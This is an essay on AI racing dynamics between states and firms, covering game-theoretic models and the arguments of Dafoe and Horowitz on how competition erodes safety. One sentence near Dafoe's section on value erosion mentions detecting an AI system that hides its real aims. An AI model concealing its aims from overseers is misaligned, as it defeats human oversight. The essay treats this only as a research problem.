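# Racing dynamics between states and firms in AI development

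## What it means for states and firms to race in AI

In a racing dynamic, each competitor speeds up or accepts more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. In artificial intelligence (AI), the competitors are companies, which want to build the most capable models, and states, which want the economic and military power they expect those models to bring. Much of the competition aims at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most valuable tasks at least as well as people and with some independence, or at superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly everything. The concern is that competitors may move faster and take larger risks than any of them would choose alone. Much of the later debate draws on accounts of this competition by two political scientists, Allan Dafoe and Michael Horowitz.

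The states that matter most in late 2026 are the United States and China. The leading American frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable models) are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three asked for strict limits on AI on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Elon Musk's AI business and Microsoft compete with them. In September, Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in raising alarms about safety (Revell, 2026, *Top AI companies call for safety measures*). China's developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

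### Three kinds of race

Writers use the word "race" for several different contests. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no shared definition of the term, and its editors, including Horowitz, note that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five races between the United States and China alone. A race can usefully be defined as a contest in which each competitor's reward depends on its position relative to the others, so that the best pace for one depends on the pace of the rest. Rapid progress alone does not make a race. Three kinds of race bear on AI, and scholars have mostly studied them separately. Zwetsloot's 2018 reading list, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, has separate headings for arms races, the spread of technology and economic models of innovation.

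In an arms race, states build up military strength in response to one another. The race has no set endpoint, and a state's strength matters relative to that of its rivals. A state that falls behind may lose territory or independence.

In a patent race, firms spend on research to reach an invention first, and the winner takes most of the prize. Economists have modelled such races since at least 1979. In the older models, a losing firm only wastes its money, and Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that the research exposes nobody to a shared disaster. AI companies have no single patent to win. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists the rewards for reaching AGI first as influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage, which combine the prizes of a patent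 race with those of an arms race.

In a contest to adopt a technology, the winner is the country or company that puts it to use most widely, regardless of who invented it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that a state might gain its advantage by spreading AGI through its economy, even if it did not lead in developing it. They also argue that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues' model partly allows for gains from adoption, since the country that comes second still receives a positive payoff because it can adopt what the other country built.

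How much speed matters depends on the kind of race. If the first lab to reach some capability shuts the others out, a one-month lead could decide the outcome, which gives developers a reason to skip a month of safety testing. If the advantage comes from adopting AI, a month matters little, and a country would do better to focus on training people and reorganising its institutions. Public argument often conflates the two. A politician who says that America must "win" may be thinking of a weapon, a market or a more productive economy, and the case for haste is different for each.

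### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard explanation for why states arm against each other when none of them wants to attack. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain, for example, once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any other country's coast or cut off its trade. Good intentions do not remove the problem, because no government can bind its successors to them. Britain's neighbours therefore respond to what the fleet could do, and Britain then has more to fear from them.

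Jervis argues that how badly states suffer from this depends on two variables. One is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory, which gives attack the advantage, or to protect one's own, which gives defence the advantage. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with fifty cents of defence. If one side spends an extra $100, the other needs to spend $50 in response, the first then needs to spend at most $25, and the buildup tapers off. If offsetting a dollar takes two dollars, the responses grow to $200, then $400, and keep growing. An advantage for attack also benefits whoever strikes first in a crisis.

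The other variable is whether observers can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Fortifications cannot march into a neighbour's territory. Where the difference is visible, a state can protect itself without frightening anyone, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys. Jervis combined the two variables into four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
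|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but states' needs may be compatible |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get warning | Doubly stable |

Attack and defence seem hard to tell apart in AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so checking on a rival would mean prying into its military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect the opposite for superintelligence. They think a project to build it would stand out from civilian AI and stay apart from the rest of the economy, conditions under which states have managed to verify agreements before. Vaynman and Volpe are discussing AI in general, while Katzke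 and Futerman have one enormous state project in mind. The companies of 2026 fit the first description better, since they sell models to ordinary customers while they pursue AGI.

Researchers disagree about whether AI would favour attack or defence, and the dispute centres on nuclear weapons. Jervis treated nuclear deterrence as the equivalent of an advantage for defence because, although nobody can protect their cities, attacking is pointless when the victim can destroy the attacker in return. The argument for racing to superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman reconstruct it, assumes that the winner could overcome this deterrence and disarm a nuclear power. James Fearon, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI could not do so reliably, because planners could never test such a strike in the real world and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements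 and other means of delivery. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state that falls behind in AI still cannot be safely invaded, so it has much less reason to fear losing the race. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so one who wrongly expects a disarming strike may still attack to prevent it.

The general link between an advantage for attack and danger has exceptions. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, used a formal model to argue that a greater advantage for attack leads to better outcomes under certain conditions.

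Glaser (2004) argued in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a buildup can still be the best way for a state to protect itself, depending on its situation, even after accounting for the risk of provoking a war. He considers a race dangerous when it follows from a buildup that suits the state's situation badly and so leaves the state less secure than before.

How a state should respond to a rival depends largely on what the rival wants. Glaser (2024) wrote in *Fear Factor* that a greedy state should be deterred with more military strength and a clear show of resolve. With an insecure state, governments need to consider the security dilemma, because the same show of strength will feed its fear. Governments can be too forceful or too understanding. Jervis's example of too much understanding is Britain's treatment of Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances.

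American moves in AI can look threatening to other countries even when the people making them present them as caution. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported the view of Chinese experts that this call and the opposing refusal to stop were both meant to contain China. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, so it is weak evidence of what China's leaders privately believe, but it is the kind of reading that Jervis's account would lead us to expect.

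### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

A small example shows precisely what the pressure to race is. Two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

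If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way about A. So both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Mutual racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either party could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

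Next, suppose that a developer racing alone may cause an accident in its hurry, and that this risk lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (3 against 2.5). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 against 1), so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but go hungry if one leaves to chase a rabbit. Players in a stag hunt don't want to cheat a partner they can rely on, but they may defect if they doubt the partner will cooperate.

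Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Holding back earns A an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and racing earns 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Two competitors who both prefer mutual restraint will therefore race if each sees a 60% chance that the other will hold back. The threshold is higher when being left behind is worse. If the party that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 1, *p* must exceed 80%. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited did more than anything else to drive the security dilemma. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed it meant near-certain catastrophe.

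The example is too simple because it changes only one number, and an accident with a very powerful AI could also ruin the party that held back. The 2026 online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* covers that case. Let *W* be the value of winning with a system that stays under control, *D* the size of the loss if control fails, and *q* the chance of failure. If neither side builds, both get zero. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which falls below zero once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if *D* equals *W* and 10% if *D* is nine times *W*.

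The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, and the essay concludes that fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but fear of losing can still keep both sides racing because it raises the confidence each side needs before it will hold back, as the step from two thirds to 80% shows.

Researchers disagree about which game-theoretic model describes the competition between the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual argument for racing, which treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and finds that the two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. According to Abraham and colleagues, the right model depends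 on whether the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. Katzke and Futerman argue for a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt, because a technology powerful enough to defeat a superpower would also be powerful enough to provoke a war over it, or to destroy its owner if control failed.

The two sides may also face different incentives. Roussel and colleagues modelled a leader and a laggard, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if they consider the damage from a loss of control small enough, and both pause if they consider it very large. Between these extremes, the model produces either a stag hunt or an uneven case in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. These authors mostly agree on the logic but differ over the payoffs, and behaviour depends on the payoffs as decision-makers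 see them.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects what an agreement would have to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise does little to restrain either side, because each gains by breaking it even if the other keeps it. Restraint requires either penalties large enough to change the payoffs or, as Jervis notes, a game that repeats indefinitely. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to break a promise that the other keeps, so an agreement mainly needs verification, which lets each side check that the other complies. A government that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma may give up on an achievable agreement, while one that makes the opposite mistake may sign an agreement that the other side intends to break.

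Planners can also easily overlook mutual restraint when they compare their options. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum that recommended building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

### How the contest of firms and the contest of states feed each other

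The two-player example treats each country as a single decision-maker, but actual competition happens at two levels. Firms race other firms at home and abroad while their governments race each other, and each race gives the participants in the other reasons to hurry.

A company can oppose a limit by saying that it would help the rival state. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that technology companies benefit when governments accept this argument, and adds that talk of an arms race helps produce the insecurity it describes. A foreign company's plans can serve as evidence. After a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Alibaba's roadmap and warned that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues recount. State rivalry can also give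 a company a reason to build AI. Amodei wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman).

Governments rely on private companies for much of the national power they hope to gain from AI, so they are reluctant to slow those companies down. David Sacks, a former White House "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that the country could lose its lead of six to nine months through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would mean losing the edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves, as Qi reported. Asked whether the industry should slow down, President Trump replied that the United States was "leading China in AI" and should stay there, according to Chen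 (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. In a partial reversal of the usual roles, the heads of several leading labs were by then asking for a slower pace, while elected officials cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down.

Competition at one level, between states or between firms, can undermine restraint at the other. Suppose the two labs in the stag hunt above are American and both hold back, for a payoff of 3 each. If a Chinese developer uses the pause to win their customers, that payoff might fall to 2.4. A lab that breaks away alone still gets 2.5, so it breaks away, and the labs are back in a prisoner's dilemma although nothing between them has changed. How far the payoff falls depends on how much the Chinese developer can advance without the American labs. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis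 says* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews.com, relays the argument that China's progress depends closely on the pace set in the United States. If so, an American slowdown would slow both countries, and the labs' payoff would stay closer to 3.

Two governments may agree on a limit, but the agreement holds only if each can make its own companies obey, and those companies still have rivals at home. Companies can also know more than their governments do, since a lab's internal models may be well ahead of those it has released. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a longer delay before rivals can see such progress makes it more tempting to break a pause, because the cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose including firms from the start, in a cartel of leading states and companies. Firms would accept standards that make military AI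 recognisable and in return keep access to lucrative markets.

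## Dafoe's account: competition drives adoption and erodes safety

The two-player examples rest on the assumption that a competitor who holds back alone ends up worse off. Allan Dafoe has spent much of his career studying why this would be true, first for technology in general and then for AI. He argues that competition pushes groups to adopt powerful technology whether or not they want it, and to give up safety and other things they care about when keeping those things would make them fall behind. Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. By 2025 he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the competitors he writes about.

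### How competition spreads a technology

Dafoe's account began in a debate about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Some writers of the 1960s to 1980s, such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, described technology almost as an independent force. The social constructivists, a later generation of sociologists and historians, replied that close study of how a machine came about reveals only people making decisions, often with little idea of where these would lead. Dafoe started a doctorate at Cornell in a social constructivist department. He recalled in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the department regarded determinism as a position nobody seriously held.

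Dafoe thought the constructivists had left the largest patterns unexplained. Archaeologists usually find simpler societies the deeper they dig. Human wishes alone can't explain such trends, because some trends hurt the people who lived through them. Farming probably worsened the median person's health for thousands of years, yet it spread. He compares the determinists to someone who notices that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead but doesn't know how the moon could move water. The pattern they noticed is real, but critics can fairly ask for a mechanism.

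The mechanism he proposes is military and economic competition, and it works in four steps:

1. A new technology appears, and each group is free to use it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes that group richer or militarily stronger than its neighbours.
3. Every way of life needs resources to sustain itself and to spread, so the neighbours must now compete for resources with a stronger rival.
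4. The neighbours adopt the technology as well, or they lose their resources to the group that did.

After enough rounds, nearly every surviving group uses the technology, including groups that would have preferred a world without it. Dafoe accepts an old saying that technology merely opens a door, and he told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". The four steps don't imply that the technology is good for anyone, because a practice can make each group stronger than neighbours who lack it and still leave everyone worse off once they all have it.

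The argument holds only if the technology gives a real advantage in the contest and rivals can reach a group that abstains. It also applies to large populations over long periods. Dafoe thinks constructivists and determinists often disagree because they study different scales, with constructivists seeing choices in sources such as the minutes of meetings while determinists compare centuries and see constraints. He pictures several layers of selection, with psychology and culture at the bottom, economic and military competition above them, and the natural environment at the top. A society could therefore outcompete all its neighbours and still fail because it ruined the environment it depended on. He concedes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which leaves countries more room to choose, although warnings about national security still influence domestic politics.

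His main historical case is Japan. As he tells it, Japan had firearms when the Tokugawa shoguns came to power, and the new rulers suppressed them to preserve a feudal order with the samurai at the top. They gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot the skill. The suppression lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that moved upwind without sails, demonstrated what his cannon could do to the shore, and promised to return in a year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. Japan's rulers could reject the gun only as long as stronger states left them alone. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, added that they had so long because Japan is an island, and that a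 state on the Asian steppe would have felt the threat much sooner.

Dafoe picked Japan because it is an unusually clear case. Outsiders imposed the change by visible force, whereas in most cases people anticipate the pressure or copy neighbours they admire, which historians can't easily distinguish from free choice. One clear case shows that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it does. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan modernised its state successfully while Qing China failed, and they point out that states differ in their ability to modernise. Dafoe's four steps allow for both outcomes, since a group either adopts or loses out. This makes the argument hard to refute with any single country, and it doesn't predict which outcome a country will have.

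The essay *No True Scotland* argues that more branches of the technological tree were viable than people tend to assume, citing premodern societies whose technology diverged in surprising ways. It acknowledges that these cases may not carry over to the modern era. Societies with little contact often competed less, so the examples fit Dafoe's conditions at least as well as they count against his theory.

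### What makes an AI race likely

Dafoe brought this way of thinking to AI in two works with the main title *AI Governance*. The first (2018) is a research agenda for the field, and the second (2022) is the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues.

In the agenda, Dafoe likewise defines a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage. AI could plausibly offer such gains because it is a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, serves as an input to many activities and prompts further inventions. In the chapter, Dafoe adds that AI is strategic. Drawing on a 2021 paper he wrote with Jeffrey Ding, he uses that word for technologies essential to national power and to the industry that supports a military. He thinks a country can hardly remain a great power without mature versions of these technologies. If governments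 believe this about AI, each has a reason to keep up even if it dislikes what AI does to its society.

A race can start simply because governments believe the stakes are high. Dafoe uses the Soviet satellite Sputnik as an example. American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that Sputnik was unimportant. Within months, the country had still reoriented its technology policy and set up ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA. He thought the closest AI had come to a Sputnik moment by 2018 was the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which mostly affected people in East Asian countries where Go is highly regarded.

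Dafoe nonetheless finds the phrase "AI arms race" misleading. When he wrote the chapter, governments' efforts mostly concerned supply chains, industry, scientific capability and prestige, and involved few weapons. He prefers "strategic technology competition" or "the AI race".

### What makes an AI race dangerous

A race is dangerous if making AI systems safe takes time. Dafoe suggested in the agenda that great caution before deploying powerful systems may be close to necessary and sufficient for making them safe, and that actors who expect large rewards for being first will not be cautious enough. The harm depends on how hard safety is. On an optimistic view, preventing catastrophe would add 1–10% to the cost of developing a system. On a middling view it would add 10–100%. On a pessimistic view it would add more than 100%, and the task would resemble a moon landing that engineers must get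 right without a test launch.

Suppose a system takes two years to build and the nearest rival is three months behind. If safety work adds 5% to that time, the leading lab spends about five weeks on it and still finishes first. If it adds 50%, the lab needs another year and finishes well after a rival that skips the work. The same race can therefore be nearly harmless or very dangerous, depending on how much time safety takes.

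Competition does not always work against safety, even on the middling view. Companies don't want to build bridges that fall down, and if their incentives to build safely are weak at first, accidents can strengthen those incentives by bringing lawsuits, angry customers and regulation. Dafoe thinks things are most likely to go wrong if reckless development causes no recoverable accidents that people could learn from, and if much of the safety work can only be done once the powerful system exists.

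Commercial examples give this argument some support. Dafoe mentions Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and Uber's efforts to catch up in self-driving cars, both of which led to deaths. He says only that pressure for profit appears to have led the firms to take excessive risks, and he also refers readers to a favourable assessment of aviation's safety institutions. Aviation is arguably just as good an example of regulators making a competitive industry very safe.

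Dafoe also considers it plausible that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. But he asks whether this conclusion is robust, and cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart. Dafoe later worked on a formal race model with Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager. If close races are more dangerous, a leading lab should keep its methods secret so that others can't catch up, which goes against the openness that most AI researchers still valued in 2018.

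In the chapter, Dafoe also tries to estimate how much risk rational leaders would accept. He uses a game called the war of attrition, in which two players keep raising the risk until one concedes. Under typical assumptions, each player accepts risk equivalent to losing, on average, a third of the prize's value. For example, suppose each player's valuation of the prize is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each knows only its own. Auction theory implies that the two players' expected losses from this risk add up to the expected value of the lower valuation, which is 1/3. Each player's expected loss is therefore 1/6, a third of the average valuation of 1/2.

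If winning would improve on the status quo by as much as nuclear war would worsen it, giving up a third of the prize is equivalent to accepting a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. Dafoe concludes that such a leader should be willing to race at a risk of up to 33%. "Up to" seems wrong, since the third is an average and a leader who valued the prize more would accept more risk. The number also depends entirely on how much leaders think is at stake, so it illustrates how rational people could accept an appalling risk but isn't a forecast.

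Real leaders may do worse than the model predicts. They may act like bidders in an auction where every bidder pays. Some bidders fail to see that all but one of them should stay out, then keep bidding to avoid a loss, so auctioning $10 can raise more than $10. Leaders may also care about honour, or about winning for its own sake. Dafoe also points to disagreement over what counts as safe, which is perhaps the problem most relevant to AI. If safety depends on contested theories, each developer will tend to favour the theory that makes its own work look careful. Each then believes the other is reckless and takes more risk in response, even though neither set out to lower its standards.

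### From structural risk to value erosion

Competition can erode safety without anyone acting maliciously or any engineer making a mistake. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this kind of risk structural and distinguished it from misuse and accidents. Misuse and accidents usually involve an identifiable person who could have prevented the harm with better motives or more care, while structural risk comes from the incentives that everyone faces. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, but it would be odd to blame any one engineer or driver for these. In an AI race, replacing a reckless chief executive with a careful one may achieve little if investors and customers then move to a more reckless company.

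Dafoe extends the same reasoning beyond safety to value erosion. He argues that competition can push people to sacrifice something they value wherever it conflicts with performance in a high-stakes contest. Privacy and equality are among his examples. Human control over weapons may be another. The US Department of Defense long preferred to keep a human involved in decisions to use force, but even supporters of that policy have conceded that it can't work when a response must be instant.

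Dafoe also lists competitive markets. He quotes Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the familiar appeal to a rival state: breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies".

Dafoe's 2018 agenda lists value erosion as a source of catastrophic risk, alongside lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, and AI systems that do not share human values. Value erosion is the slowest of the four. Even a world that avoided every sudden disaster could drift towards whatever competes best, as people repeatedly gave up a little of what they care about.

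A common objection is that centuries of technological progress and competition have, on the whole, made people richer and freer. Dafoe replies that this trend is only about two hundred years old. Earlier technological revolutions did not obviously help people, and the industrial one may have helped because machines made human labour more valuable. States became strong by having educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces labour more than it complements it, and if governments need their citizens less, the same competition could start to harm people. This reply shows that past progress doesn't guarantee future progress. But whether value erosion will happen depends largely on how far AI will substitute for human work, which is an economic question the theory can't answer.

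Dafoe described a limit on value erosion in his conversation with 80,000 Hours. An AI assistant that ignores instructions or behaves dangerously is a bad product, so companies have strong commercial reasons to make their systems do what users want. Researchers concerned about AGI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe guessed that without them, the market might have produced something equivalent about two years later. Competition therefore erodes only the values that reduce performance, and it can strengthen others. The safety work most at risk is work that today's products don't need. Dafoe's example is detecting a system that hides its real aims, a problem that might first arise around the time AI becomes powerful enough for it to matter.

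### Why great-power rivalry is hard to govern

Within a country, a legislature can require every company to take the same precautions, so no company loses ground by taking them. States have no such authority above them, a condition international relations scholars call anarchy. Dafoe regards rivalry between great powers under anarchy as the hardest obstacle to governing AI. Shared goals are not enough to overcome it. Practically everyone agrees that nuclear war would be bad, yet governments have been unable to cut the world's arsenal even to the low hundreds, and about 2,000 warheads were on high alert when he wrote the chapter.

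AI is probably harder to control than nuclear weapons. Dafoe's chapter summarises six differences that he and Waqar Zaidi set out in 2021. Dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate from beneficial ones, its civilian value is much greater, and the people and equipment that produce it are more widely spread. Its risks are harder to understand, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test but would struggle to detect a dangerous cyberweapon. The sixth difference is that the advantage a country gains from staying ahead in AI may not level off. Once a state can reliably retaliate with thermonuclear weapons, more warheads add little, and China kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. If each further advance in AI brings as much advantage as the one before, no state reaches a point where it can stop without putting itself at a disadvantage.

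### Routes out of a race

A race can end when one side decides the risk is too high and drops out. Better information about the dangers makes this more likely, as does anything that lets leaders withdraw without humiliation. The rival may then become more ambitious, though Dafoe expects the overall risk to usually fall. One side could also try to stop the other by force, which might be as dangerous as the race.

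The alternative is mutual restraint. This often starts with informal norms and moves through treaties to permanent institutions. Dafoe conjectured in 2018 that cooperation on AI would be more likely under six conditions:

| Condition for cooperation | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Possibly favourable, if they come to see racing as an existential risk |
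| They otherwise trust each other | Favourable compared with earlier arms races |
| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable |
| They can verify compliance quickly and publicly | Unfavourable, though technical work might help |
| Being cheated would do limited damage | Unfavourable, though technical work might help |
| Neither gains much by cheating | Unfavourable |

The second favourable condition was already out of date when Dafoe's chapter appeared. The chapter itself describes American export controls, Chinese restrictions on Western technology companies, and growing political suspicion of joint research. This leaves a shared fear of disaster as the main favourable condition and makes research on verification more valuable.

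Dafoe's agenda describes four kinds of international body that could help govern AI, from weakest to strongest. The first would only set safety standards, which Dafoe thought feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would also check compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions. The third would enforce the rules itself. The fourth would hold a monopoly on developing militarily important AI. An American proposal after the Second World War would have given an Atomic Development Authority similar control over dangerous nuclear materials. Such a body might end the race, but it would concentrate enormous power, and Dafoe acknowledges that remedies for anarchy risk global totalitarianism.

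In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe ranked coordination above technical safety in one respect. If researchers only mostly solved the problem of making AI do what its operators intend, systems would be reliable only up to some level of capability, and a coordinated world could stay below it. Without coordination, even perfectly obedient systems could lead to catastrophe, because rival powers would use them against each other. Dafoe called this a strong claim and offered it partly to motivate research on AI that helps people and states cooperate. His argument makes safety depend more on politics than on engineering, and the table above gives little reason to think coordination will be easier to achieve than technical safety.

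### Does talk of inevitability take away people's choices?

Critics of technological determinism worry that people who believe a technology is coming regardless will stop trying to influence it. Dotson (2015) describes determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognised in the study of science and technology, and cites Dafoe among the scholars who have examined how people come to see a technology as unavoidable. Applied to AI, the objection is that nothing guarantees that AGI will arrive or take any particular form. When companies and experts speak as if it were certain, citizens lose the chance to imagine alternatives, and the prediction may then come true because people acted on it.

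In reply, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that reformers need an accurate picture of what is possible. Some efforts meet a counterpressure that cancels them out. A group that doesn't expect this will waste its energy, and would do better to look for efforts that would have lasting effects. One approach is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, inventors could in principle have developed the seatbelt before the car, so that drivers had it from the start. Dafoe warns that even this is difficult, because someone has to identify two workable paths that the market isn't already pursuing and predict the consequences of each.

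The reply answers the charge of fatalism but only part of the objection. Whether a given effort will meet resistance is an empirical question. Reformers may underestimate the pressure and fail, or overestimate it and give up on things they could have achieved, in which case no later failure reveals their mistake. The people best placed to make such judgements about AI also tend to work for AI companies, which benefit if the public believes that development can't be stopped. Dafoe himself works at Google DeepMind. He worked out the selection argument and wrote the 2018 agenda before he joined, so the company's interests can't explain them, but readers may reasonably be more cautious about what he said in 2025. His proposals for international oversight, however, would constrain his employer along with everyone else.

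### Selection over a few years

The selection argument is most convincing over centuries. Japan's rulers did without guns for about two hundred years before anyone forced them to change. A race to AGI might last a few years, and no great power is likely to collapse in that time because it used too little AI. Selection in the literal sense, where groups that fail to adopt a technology lose their resources to groups that do, is too slow to drive what governments are doing now.

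Competitive pressure can work faster on companies than on states, since a lab that falls behind may lose customers, staff and investors within months. States respond mainly to losses they anticipate. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation, who observed that engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash a plane to learn that the wing is bad. Leaders can likewise imagine losing a contest and act before it happens. The American politicians who rejected a moratorium in September 2026 were reacting to a loss they expected, since by their own account the United States was still ahead.

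Engineers can test a design reliably in a wind tunnel, but leaders have no comparable way to test their expectations about AI. In the late 1920s some military analysts believed that unstoppable bombers would soon drop poison gas on cities and transform warfare. Dafoe credits them with foreseeing the logic of the nuclear age, but they were wrong about both the weapon and the date, so a government that followed their forecast would have prepared for the wrong war. Those who make such errors eventually lose out to competitors, but this may not happen within a few years, and leaders can keep racing because of a mistaken belief. Because racing depends on what leaders believe, they also have more choice than the image of people forced through a door suggests, since evidence and agreements can change their expectations.

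Dafoe's own point about scale leads to a similar conclusion. If choices matter most in the short run, they should matter a good deal in a race of a few years. Dafoe seems to agree, since he told 80,000 Hours, when explaining why he had joined DeepMind, that in pivotal moments much depends on the ideas and character of the few people who make the decisions.

The incentive to cut corners remains, because it needs only a large reward for being ahead, whether or not selection operates. The history of technology supports the prediction that useful AI will eventually spread almost everywhere, but not the claim that nobody can slow down for a year or two. A delay that short would hardly show in a history of Japan's guns, but it could matter for AI safety. In the agenda, Dafoe describes a view that two years of safety work, after the powerful system exists, would turn an almost impossible problem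 into a manageable one.

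## Horowitz's account: power depends on who adopts AI well

In Dafoe's four steps, a group whose neighbours have grown stronger through a new technology either adopts it or loses out. Michael Horowitz has spent much of his career studying why some states manage to adopt new technologies and others don't. He argues that a country's power depends less on inventing a technology or getting it first than on reorganising to use it well.

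Horowitz directs Perry World House, a centre for international affairs at the University of Pennsylvania. From 2022 to 2024 he was a deputy assistant secretary in the US Department of Defense, where he worked on emerging military capabilities.

### Money and organisation

Horowitz set out his adoption capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that once states know about a military innovation, its spread depends mostly on the "financial intensity" and "organizational capital" that adoption requires (his terms, as given in a Strategic Studies Quarterly review).

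Financial intensity is the cost of adopting an innovation. It depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial, since a state can more easily buy or copy what companies already sell. Organisational capital is a military's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. These changes are hardest when they alter what the military sees as its main task or threaten the status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Horowitz expects organisations to cope better if they are young, spend heavily on research or define their main task broadly.

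Expensive innovations can favour richer and more powerful countries, according to Princeton University Press's summary of the book. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation tend to favour newer competitors, which have fewer habits to unlearn. Suicide bombing, one of the book's cases, costs very little, but long-established armed groups with settled methods were less likely to adopt it than young ones.

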